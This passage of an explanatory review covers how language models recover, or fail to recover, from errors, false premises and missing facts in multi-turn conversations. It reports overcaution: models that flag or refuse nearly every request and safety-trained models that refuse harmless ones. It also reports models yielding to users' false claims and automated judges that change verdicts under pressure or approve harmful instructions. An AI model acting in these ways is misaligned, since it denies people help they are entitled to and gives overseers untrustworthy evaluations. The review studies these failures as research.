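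| Perturbation | Task accuracy | Information correctness | Task progression | Reasoning validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 9.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Evidence | 21.7 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning | 50.7 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| Conclusion | 31.5 | 22.4 | 17.5 | 31.7 |

Models that did better on the clean tasks were not always more robust. GPT-5.6 solved 96.4% of the clean tasks in the false-premise test, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 94.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 89.1%. When the tasks included a false premise, it solved about 65%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Claude Opus 5.

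### Progress without correctness

Faulty evidence lowered task accuracy by almost 22 points but task progression by just over 1 point. When the perturbation altered the data, every model lost between 34 and 53 points of accuracy and less than 4 points of progression. The models kept completing steps and passing results to the next step, so a user watching them would have seen little sign of the errors.

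Part of this contrast comes from how the measures are calculated. Suppose an error affects only the last of eight turns. Task accuracy for that conversation falls from 100% to zero, while a measure that averages over turns falls by only an eighth. Reasoning validity is fairer to compare with progression because both average over turns. With faulty evidence, reasoning validity fell by 6.2 points, still five times as much as progression.

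Another difficulty is that Lyu and colleagues always count the answer to the original problem as right. When the data have been altered, this is fair only if the model can detect that something is wrong, for example because the numbers clash with an earlier turn or with well-known facts. Otherwise, a model that calculates correctly from the data it received is marked wrong. When a necessary condition is missing, the best reply may be a question, which does not match the reference answer either.

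Claude Opus 5 and human annotators judged the turns separately, with the model and version hidden, and a turn counted as correct only if both approved it. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the eight models tested, but the human check limits any advantage this gave it.

### Effects that appear late and stay

An error can be harmless until the model uses it. If the traveller from York gives the wrong price for her return ticket, the assistant can still recommend the right outward train. The error matters only when she asks what the whole trip will cost.

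Lyu and colleagues define onset as the first turn at which the perturbed run does worse than the clean run. Onset came at least two turns later in 74% of failures after a wrong citation and 58% after altered data. Unusual terms took effect at once in 94% of cases, unsupported causal claims in 84% and contradictory statements in 82%. A test that checks only the reply immediately after the perturbation would miss most of the failures that follow a wrong citation.

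Lyu and colleagues then sort the effects by what happens after the onset:

- A local effect is confined to the turn where it begins.
- A recovered effect spreads to later turns but disappears before the end.
- A persistent effect is still visible at the final turn.

These models recovered from 17.1% of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they began. They rarely repaired an error on their own once later steps depended on it.

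The 17.1% leaves out local effects, which include errors that a model corrected in the next turn, so it is not the share of all errors that the models corrected. Effects that begin at the final turn also count as local, although the model has no chance to correct them. Some of the effects may be due to chance, and comparing two clean runs in the same way would show how many.

### Position and repetition

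Some perturbations did more damage when they came later in the conversation. Moving them from an early to a late position raised the average loss of accuracy from 3.4 to 9.6 points for unusual terms, from 3.7 to 10.9 for changed units, and from 30.6 to 37.3 for misleading suggestions about the method. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late error leaves the model less time to check and correct its work. If so, the models recover from some early errors, even though most effects that spread are never undone. Alternatively, the final answer may depend more directly on whatever came shortly before it.

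Some perturbations reduced accuracy much more when they were repeated. With three contradictory statements instead of one, the loss of accuracy rose from 59.2 to 76.2 points. With three misleading suggestions about the method, it rose from 44.8 to 72.5. A single unsupported causal claim lowered accuracy by 87.7 points, so repetition could add little and raised the loss only to 90.1.

### The user's words or the model's own answers?

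After three rounds of pressure, the conversation history contains the user's arguments for the wrong answer and, often, the model's own statement of it. A retraction leaves both in place, and Shnaidman acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate their effects.

In his control conversations, when an earlier message only mentioned the wrong option, the model's reply did not repeat it, yet the hysteresis gap was as large as 0.165. This suggests that the user's words alone can have a lasting effect. The model's own errors can also lower accuracy by themselves. In the running-total experiment described in the first section, accuracy fell when the researchers planted errors in the model's past answers, even though the user never said anything false.

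Measuring how much the user's claims and the model's wrong answers each contribute to the same failure would take four versions of one conversation: one with both, one with only the claims, one with only the wrong answers, and one with neither. None of the experiments discussed here includes all four.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) keeps the error the same and changes only who appears to have made it. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that already begins with the false answer. Other tasks contain errors in longer mathematical solutions.

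If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it must have the necessary knowledge. Tsui measures how much of this ability the model fails to use on its own text:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the fraction by which a model's correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. It counts as zero if the model never corrects the error in the user's message. On simple questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer in 90.6% of cases when the error was the user's and in 46.2% when it was in the model's own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%.

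The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected its own errors more often than the user's.

Training explains at least part of this difference. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data. The typical example contained none in most collections for ordinary chat models, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, but they still helped the model correct mathematical errors.

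Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached in its reasoning mode. Every answer before "Wait" was wrong, so these experiments do not show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. The experiments with "Think again" and similar challenges suggest that this can happen.

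### What the blind spot does not show

Tsui's comparison separates a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it, but it does not fully isolate the effect of who wrote the error. The model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but continues an existing reply when the error is in its own text. Tsui points out that his design cannot vary the speaker and the position separately.

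In a longer conversation, by the time a user retracts a claim, the model has finished its wrong answer and at least one user message follows it. The model then starts a new reply, as it does with the user's error in Tsui's test. A model with a large blind spot may therefore correct an earlier reply more readily than a sentence it has just written.

The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to catch these errors, but may have lacked it for the rest. We therefore can't infer from the large blind spot for planted errors how many real mistakes a model could correct if they came from someone else.

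Whether an error comes from the user or the model affects the model's internal activations, at least in the two small models that Tsui examined. He calculated the average difference in activations between the two cases. Shifting the activations towards the user case made both models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

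### Removing the model's replies

If a model's earlier answers cause the trouble, an application could leave them out. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of real conversations with four models, reports that replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the next reply with about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any history. The study also found cases of "context pollution", in which an error or a stylistic habit spread from one reply to later ones.

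Li and colleagues' experiment on split requests shows why removing everything is still a poor general rule. Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" produced a small average gain, but there were large changes in both directions. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded (51%), but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed (15%).

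The effect also depended on the model and the task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on software commands and fell by 13.3 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code that the model still needed. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average, while the other four models gained.

Replacing one reply at a time also had mixed results. In conversations where the model had done worse than it did with the complete request, 31.5% of the replacements improved the result, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made it worse. How far the replaced reply was from the end of the conversation made almost no difference, so a simple rule such as deleting the oldest replies would not single out the harmful ones.

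Some of these changes are due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even at the lowest randomness setting.

The experiment isolates the effect of the model's own replies better than Shnaidman's does, because the user's messages stayed the same. It shows that a model's own replies can cause it to make mistakes even when the user's messages are correct. But because the users never made a false claim, it doesn't show whether the model's replies or the user's messages matter more after a user has pushed a wrong answer.

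### Finding the turn that went wrong

A better repair would remove the harmful part of a conversation and keep the rest. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) developed a method called Loci for conversations in which an assistant gradually works out what the user wants. After each exchange, the assistant notes a condition that rules out some possibilities. If it misunderstands an answer, it may rule out what the user wants. It discovers the mistake only when the user rejects its proposal, and even then it can't tell from the rejection which note was wrong.

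Loci considers every remaining possibility and checks which notes would have to be wrong if that were what the user wanted. Each note then receives a score:

score of a note = total probability of the remaining possibilities that the note rules out

Suppose the assistant has noted that the traveller must arrive before 11:00 and will pay at most £50. It proposes the 07:30 at £48, and she rejects it. Three trains remain: the 08:30, which costs £62; the 09:30, which costs £39 and arrives at 11:25; and a third, which costs £45 and arrives at noon. The price note rules out only the 08:30, while the arrival note rules out the other two. If all three are equally likely to be the one she wants, the arrival note scores 2/3 and the price note 1/3, so the assistant should suspect the arrival note first.

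Loci assigns less probability to possibilities that would require several notes to be wrong. How much less depends on how reliable the notes are assumed to be. Because one possibility can contradict several notes, Loci can also find more than one error.

The highest score determines what the assistant does next. If the score is low, the assistant keeps its notes and continues. If it is high, the assistant deletes the suspicious note. If it is in between, the assistant asks the user to confirm the condition.

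Morosini and colleagues tested this in a guessing game similar to Twenty Questions, in which Llama 3.1-8B asked the questions and spontaneously misunderstood some of the answers. The table shows how many more exchanges the model needed, on average, to find the right answer after a failure.

| Repair | Further exchanges |
|---|---|
| Start again from the beginning | 41.8 |
| Ask the user to confirm notes, latest first | 20.2 |
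| Ask the user to confirm notes, highest Loci score first | 12.0 |
| Delete notes with the highest Loci score without asking | 11.1 |
| Keep, confirm or delete depending on the score | 8.1 |

Restarting was by far the worst choice in the guessing game, although deleting the history was the best repair in Shnaidman's experiment. His final question contained everything the model needed, so deleting the history lost nothing useful. In the guessing game, a restart discards the correct answers along with the wrong ones, and the model may misunderstand the user again. A third test used requests such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a town, where the user could quickly repeat the few requirements. A restart took 3.2 exchanges in that test, not much more than the 2.6 with Loci.

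Llama 3.1-8B was worse at finding its own mistakes. When the researchers asked it to rank the suspicious notes and the assistant confirmed them in that order, recovery took more exchanges than with Loci, which needed 41% fewer on average. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misunderstanding may also distort the model's diagnosis. This is plausible, but a model of this size might be equally bad at diagnosing a conversation it took no part in. Asking a different model of similar ability to rank the same notes would distinguish between the two explanations.

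Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, which is easy to produce for trains or hotels but not for an essay or a piece of advice. It also assumes that the user's goal stays the same. If the traveller rejects the 07:30 because her meeting has moved to the afternoon, the assistant will search its notes for a misunderstanding, although there was none.

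## How can genuine recovery be told from a generic fallback?

When an assistant asks a user to confirm a condition, it may have found a likely error, or it may ask every user the same thing. The reply alone often doesn't show which.

A fallback response can be mistaken for recovery, and so can an answer that is correct for the original task but that the model would have given regardless of the prompt. A model can score well by giving fallback responses if the test only counts wrong answers, or by ignoring the prompt if the test only compares replies with the original answer.

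### Correct answers that ignore the prompt

In Ismailov and Asanova's programming test, models still passed 85% of the time with 90% of the prompt removed, according to the abstract. When a swapped word reversed the task, only 54% of their programs stopped passing.

Both figures need caveats. The method section describes ten steps that each delete 10% of the remaining tokens, which would leave about 35% of the text, not 10%. The word swaps also accumulated over up to ten steps, and by the last step fewer than 30% of most models' programs still passed. The 54% therefore seems to be an average over light and heavy changes, and a single swap probably had less effect. The models also failed roughly 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit, and these failures can be mistaken for effects of the swap.

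A third set of edits replaced an ordinary noun with an obscure technical term. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. "Characters" became "glyphs", then "phonemes" (units of sound) and "morphemes" (units of meaning). All six models still split the text at the spaces and counted the pieces. The right program for these versions is unclear, so the best reply was probably a question. But the prompt required code, which Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge may have hidden the models' ability to ask.

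Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, looked for answers that survive the loss of the evidence behind them. They used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, each of which gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations. The solver works out the rules and translates new sentences. For every example in a puzzle, the researchers calculated a damage score:

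question damage = number of questions that need a word found only in that example

In the Pali puzzle, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. Majmudar and Filatova made one copy of each puzzle without the example whose removal would do the most damage, and another without a random example. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if a question had no answer.

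The models rarely abstained. GPT-5.4 abstained on two of the 106 modified puzzles, both versions of a single puzzle that it had also declined in complete form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 30, including 21 that it had attempted in complete form. But those 21 were split almost evenly between random and damaging deletions, so whether it abstained didn't depend on whether the missing example mattered.

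Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.70 on a Cherokee puzzle and 0.90 on a version without an example that the model, acting as a judge, had called critical. It may have remembered the published puzzle or inferred the missing word from related ones. The higher score could also be due to chance, because each model attempted each version only once. The damage score also counts a word as lost even if its stem appears elsewhere, so such cases suggest memorization but don't prove it.

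A tester can expose a generic fallback by changing a fact so that the right answer changes too. If the fare for the 07:30 from York rises from £48 to £70, the cheapest train that arrives before 11:00 is the 08:30, at £62. A model that still recommends the 07:30 has not used the new timetable.

### Pairing answerable and unanswerable requests

A tester can expose a fallback response by giving the model, say, 100 complete requests and a copy of each with one necessary fact removed. A reply counts as flagging a request if it indicates that the request can't be answered as written.

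| Model | Complete: correct | Complete: wrong | Complete: fallback | Incomplete: flagged | Incomplete: answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| B, which always asks for clarification | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| C, which nearly always answers | 82 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

The ranking depends on the score. Precision, recall and F1 work as they did for detecting conflicts, with abstentions in place of alarms.

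| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are not wrong answers | 82.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| Average of correct answers and correct flags | 77.5% | 50% | 43.5% |
| Abstention precision | 88% | 50% | 100% |
| Abstention recall | 75% | 100% | 5% |
| Abstention F1 | 81% | 67% | 10% |

Counting every reply that is not a wrong answer puts B first, although it never completes a task. The average of correct answers and correct flags puts A first. It still ranks B above C, which solves 82 of the complete requests, because it gives complete and incomplete requests equal weight. If only 5% of real requests were incomplete, A would handle about 80% of all requests properly, C 78% and B 5%. If fewer than about 3% were incomplete, C would overtake A.

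AbstentionBench, the large benchmark of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes questions of both kinds. The researchers focused on recall because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. Recall alone would still give B a perfect score. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain, uses F1 as its main measure on the same benchmark.

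A model can pass a paired test without understanding what is missing if the incomplete questions look different from the complete ones. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their incomplete maths and science questions by removing everything before the final question. These versions are shorter than the originals and may mention people or objects without introducing them, so a model can recognise them by their appearance.

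Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured how well wording alone reveals whether a question is answerable. He used AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector that only looked at which words appeared scored 0.87 on SelfAware, which takes the two kinds of question from different sources. It scored 0.59 on CREPE, where all the questions come from one Reddit forum and some rest on a false assumption. Removing a single fact and leaving the rest of the wording unchanged should reduce these clues further.

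### A real model that objects to everything

Wagner also found a model that behaves much like B. He gave two small models 120 CREPE questions with false assumptions and 120 without. With an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly objected to any question. He then told the models to point out a false assumption, if there was one, instead of answering.

| Model | Objected to false assumptions | Objected to sound questions |
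|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 78% |

Qwen2.5-7B could not tell questions with false assumptions from sound ones, and Llama-3.1-8B was only somewhat better. A test without the sound questions would have hidden this and shown a large improvement.

Wagner then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations and used it to choose which 35% of questions should come with the instruction to object. With this selection, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 14% of the sound questions, far fewer than before, but it caught only 42% of the false assumptions.

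### Naming the missing or conflicting item

A stricter test accepts a flag only if it identifies the problem. "Which day are you travelling?" passes, but model B fails every time. A model could still pass by always asking for the date, or for the date, budget and destination together. The test should therefore vary what is missing and penalize replies that ask for something the user has already given.

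An objection can also be specific but wrong. In Wagner's test, a model responded to one sound question by objecting that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. When Llama-3.1-8B explicitly objected to a false assumption, an automated comparison confirmed the correction in only 53% of cases. By that measure, the 74% in the table falls to 39% when the reply must also identify the right flaw. The comparison may have missed some good paraphrases, so the true figures could be higher.

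*EARS* (2026) describes similar trouble in an earlier benchmark, ConfuseBench, on which models struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison, based on 83 people's answers to maths and common-sense questions. The participants first decided whether each question was answerable, then typed either the answer or what was missing. They recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones.

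Seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters abstained less reliably than these people, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they had seen examples of both kinds and had to classify every question, while the models wrote free replies.

The models usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, and much of the rest was unnecessary. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four smaller models to stop reasoning once they had established whether information was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average, shortened the reasoning by 44% and largely preserved their ability to answer complete questions. But the automated judge accepted any form of abstention, including "I don't know", so the gain doesn't show that the models became better at naming the missing fact.

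### Supplying the item

Naming the missing fact is useful only if the model can then do the task, so the tester supplies the fact and marks the next answer. Suppose model A names the missing fact in 60 of its 75 flags and completes 48 of those 60 tasks once it has the fact. It then completes 48 of the 100 incomplete requests, compared with 80 of the complete ones. Model B completes none of the incomplete requests because it only asks again.

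This check fails if the simulated user volunteers facts the model did not ask for. A model that opened every conversation with "Could you tell me more?" and then answered would receive the missing fact without having detected that it was missing. The simulated user should answer only what the model asked, and can reply to a vague question with "What do you need to know?"

The model might also have guessed the missing fact correctly or remembered the answer. Testers can rule out most such cases by running the conversation twice with different values, such as Friday in one and Saturday in the other, and requiring the right answer both times. For a conflict, such as the one between the traveller's deadline and her late departure, they can withdraw a different condition in each run, so that a model that always recommends the same train fails one of them.

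### Attaching the reply to another prompt

The prompt-swap check tests directly whether a reply would fit anything. The tester attaches each reply to a different prompt and asks a judge, who doesn't know which pairs are genuine, whether the reply makes sense there:

prompt specificity = share of replies that fit their own prompt − share that fit the other prompt

If all of a model's replies are like "Could you give me more details?", its specificity is zero.

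A reply is best tested against the complete version of the same request. Suppose a user asks about trains from York to London without giving a date. "Which day are you travelling?" doesn't fit the complete version, because the user has given the day, but "I'm afraid I can't advise on trains from York to London" fits both versions equally well. Testing against an unrelated prompt, such as a question about a recipe, would make that refusal look specific when it only repeats the topic. Testing against another request that lacks a date would make a good question look generic, because it would fit both.

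A refusal can seem appropriate when the model has misread the prompt. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test in Telugu that asked whether a named pupil at a Japanese school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. One model garbled the names of the pupil and the school, then declined because it had no access to private information about individuals. Declining was reasonable, but the same reply would have suited a question about any private person, so it is not evidence that the model understood this one.

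The swap check measures whether a reply depends on the prompt, not whether it is correct, so the false objection about Neosporin would still score as highly specific.

### Golsefid's four-point rubric

A rubric can distinguish more kinds of reply than a simple yes or no. Golsefid used the following marks for questions that have no answer:

| Mark | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects or flags the question, for example by asking for the missing quantity |
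| 0.75 | Expresses uncertainty but does not reject the question |
| 0.25 | Stays on topic but neither mentions the problem nor commits to an answer |
| 0 | Answers confidently as if nothing were wrong |

The scale separates a hedge from a confident invention, but it has no clear place for a fallback response. A judge could reasonably give "Could you give me more details?" any of the top three marks, and a blanket refusal might earn full marks as a rejection. A model that always gave such responses would fail the answerable problems that Golsefid also tested, but its marks on the unanswerable questions alone would not show this. A separate mark for naming the right item would solve the problem.

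Models that behave very differently for a user can also have the same average on this scale. Four hedged replies average 0.75, and so do three proper flags and one confident invention. Reports should therefore give the number of replies at each mark along with the average.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the four models under test, and it used only three of the four levels. The large differences between types of question are probably still real. The models recognized missing information far more reliably than values that nobody can know yet (0.36 to 0.74) or invented people and things (0.33 to 0.67). A test that only removes facts would therefore overstate how well these models recognize unanswerable questions in general.

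### Why varied wording proves little

Dull replies were a familiar problem long before current chat models. In the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural networks on film subtitles and Twitter conversations, and the networks often replied "I don't know" because it is a likely response to almost anything. One remedy was to rank possible replies by a different score:

score = log P(reply | prompt) − λ × log P(reply)

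The second term penalizes replies that are probable regardless of the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The prompt-swap check follows the same logic. Researchers also measured variety, for example by dividing the number of distinct word pairs in a set of replies by the total number of word pairs.

A low variety score can indicate that a model keeps sending the same sentence, but variety doesn't measure whether the replies are correct. A model that apologises in a hundred different ways would score well. The score would also be misleadingly low if a model gave a hundred travellers the same correct advice to take the 07:30.

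Similarity to the clean answer is no better a test. When a fact is missing, the right reply is a question, which looks nothing like the clean answer, while a guess, right or wrong, looks very much like it. Wording can also change while behaviour stays the same. Ismailov and Asanova measured how far the models' written reasoning moved from the original as obscure terms accumulated. In more than half of the cases with a clearly noticeable change, the program still passed the original tests.

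### Can automated judges recognize evasive replies?

Most of these checks require reading thousands of replies, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Good judge models do well at labelling whether a reply did what the user asked. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5's labels with human ones for 100 replies to harmful requests. The model's labels matched the human ones in 95% of cases on compliance, but in only 83% on whether a refusal contained real alternative help and 81% on whether it suggested a morally better course of action.

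Keyword searches are an unreliable way to detect refusals, because some refusals contain no refusing phrase, and some replies state a refusal but then provide what the user asked for. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore judged each reply by what it provided, regardless of its stated intent.

Judges can also be misled by superficial signs of a good response. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a model gave step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertisement that used a spokesperson without permission. The judge found the reply acceptable because it ended with a short section on ethics.

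A judge's accuracy also varies by language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers of five Indian languages review a judge's refusal labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance), was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements. A few ambiguous prompts can therefore make a judge look unreliable, so testers should check for them before replacing the judge.

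Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. AbstentionBench's judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels in 88% of cases according to Kirichenko and colleagues, though *TIAR* reports 82.3%. Suppose a judge mislabels 12% of replies in both directions. A model that flags 5% of unanswerable requests would appear to flag about 16%, because the judge would mistake 12% of its confident answers for abstentions. A model that flags 75% would appear to flag 69%, so the gap between the two models would look smaller than it is.

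Some judges decline to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge refused a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another refused none. Leaving out the refused items can bias the result, because judges are more likely to refuse sensitive material.

Asking a judge to reconsider is not a reliable check either. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine leading models as judges on items chosen to be difficult. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average when the researchers did something that added no information, such as repeating the request. When the researchers claimed that other reviewers disagreed, the models changed 69% of their yes-or-no labels for refusals on political topics. A second judge that has not seen the first one's label is a better check.

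### When is a cautious reply the right one?

Caution is right when a wrong answer would cost more than the chance of a right one is worth. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is p − c × (1 − p). Answering is worthwhile only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is nine times the reward, that threshold rises to 90%.

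The same reasoning applies to the invented models. On the 100 complete requests, A gets 80 right and 10 wrong and falls back unnecessarily on the other 10, while C gets 82 right and 18 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, a fallback 0 and a wrong answer −c, A's total value is 80 − 10c and C's is 82 − 18c, so A is better whenever c is greater than 0.25. A's unnecessary fallbacks are a fault, but they may be preferable to C's eight additional errors.

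In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a user says that a vet prescribed her dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but she doesn't mention the dog's weight. The assistant should ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it. Their benchmark counts either reply as abstention, but it also counts "I can't answer that", which is far less useful to the owner.

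In a conversation about suicide, mentioning a crisis line is often appropriate, but it can also be a way to end the conversation. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) counts a referral or disclaimer as a form of refusal only if it replaces a substantive response. A reply that engages with the person and also gives a crisis line number counts as engaged. The same distinction would work for less serious requests, where a warning followed by a proper answer is not a fallback.

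Too much caution also causes problems. Li, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests, and that users find brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explain or redirect. Tsvilodub and colleagues argue that models should abstain only in critical cases, not whenever a request is underspecified. If the traveller has left out the day but only wants a rough idea of the fare, "About £48 if you go on Friday" is a better reply than a question. If she is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, the assistant should ask for the date first.

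## How can a recovery test be made reproducible?

The designer of a test has to define success before seeing any replies, or the definition may change to fit the results. For example, if a user asks for a fare without giving a date, the designer has to decide whether the assistant should ask for the date or estimate the fare. Later choices, such as who writes the user's messages and how many times each prompt runs, also affect the measured recovery, so another team needs to know them to repeat the test.

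### A protocol in seven steps

1. Fix the items. Give every task an identifier and write down the right final reply for each version, including when a question from the model is acceptable.
2. Check the perturbations. Before testing any model, have people confirm that each one changes the task in the intended way and in no other.
3. Run four versions of every item: clean, perturbed, repaired and neutral control. Mix the order of the runs, so that a change in the provider's system affects all versions equally.
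4. Repeat every version several times, each time in a new conversation.
5. Score the replies without knowing which version they came from.
6. Compare each item with itself across versions, as Shnaidman did.
7. Publish the prompts, transcripts, code, model version and settings.

The neutral control should be about as long as the perturbed conversation, because extra turns alone can lower accuracy, as they did in Chen, Chen and colleagues' study of changed requests.

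### Checking that a perturbation works

Each kind of perturbation can fail in its own way, so the reviewers need a specific criterion for each.

| Perturbation | What reviewers should confirm | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The model receives the new date or can look it up | Monday's date appears with the message |
| Repeated | The message contains nothing new | The question has the same wording and no complaint |
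| Contradictory | No reply can meet both requirements | No train leaves after nine and arrives before 11:00 |
| Incomplete | Different values of the missing fact lead to different right replies | The right train depends on the day |

Automatic checks, such as Golsefid's, can do much of this work, but people should still inspect at least a small sample. If reviewers find no faults in 60 randomly chosen perturbations, probably fewer than 5% of the full set are faulty.

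### Replaying a history or letting it develop

A tester can write the whole conversation in advance, including the assistant's earlier replies, and have each model produce only the final reply. Every model then gets the same input, and another team can reuse it. The drawback is that the model didn't write the replies it is supposed to build on.

Replaying only the user's messages causes a different problem, because a fixed reply such as "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense when the assistant's question changes (*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, 2026). If the assistant asks the traveller whether she is going on Friday or Saturday, a scripted "yes" adds an unintended perturbation.

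In a live conversation, the user responds to what the model wrote. This is more realistic, but the conversation differs from run to run. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) notes that this makes the right answer hard to define, which leads benchmarks to use automated judges of uncertain reliability. The paper instead builds long conversations from complete tasks whose answers can still be checked.

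A replay measures how a given history affects the final reply. A live test, such as Lyu and colleagues' science problems, also measures the effect of any mistakes the model adds to the history, for example by repeating the user's false claim.

In a branching design, the tester runs one live conversation up to the perturbation, saves it, and continues from there in each of the four versions. All versions of an item then have the same early turns, so those turns cannot explain a difference between them. Because one saved conversation may be unusual, the tester should create several for each item.

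### Scripted and simulated users

A script is enough for many recovery tests, since a retraction or a repeated question can be worded the same way every time. Testing recovery from a missing fact often requires a user who responds to the model's questions. Researchers usually have a language model play this user, but real people behave differently from it in ways that matter for recovery.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave most of their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and changed their approach without comment when the assistant made a mistake. The assistant therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

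On the paper's 100-point scale of similarity to human users, different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A more capable model was not necessarily more lifelike, since GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and GPT-5 scored 72.4.

In a recovery test, such a user may supply the missing fact without being asked. A user who never objects to mistakes also puts the assistant under less pressure than many real customers would.

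The choice of model to simulate the user can affect the result as much as a perturbation does. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people. On tasks where the assistant had failed all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers selected tasks by the results of those runs. If the assistant failed a task five times through bad luck, it will usually do better on that task later. This selection effect does not explain the second gap, although each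 figure rests on only three tasks.

The simulated users also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Testers who need a simulated user should try at least two models in the role and have people play it for some items. They should also count how often the simulated user reveals a fact the assistant did not ask for.

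### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical replies, but they often don't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation between replies to the same prompt to how servers group requests. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch affects the order of the additions. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the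 reply may then differ.

The company sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

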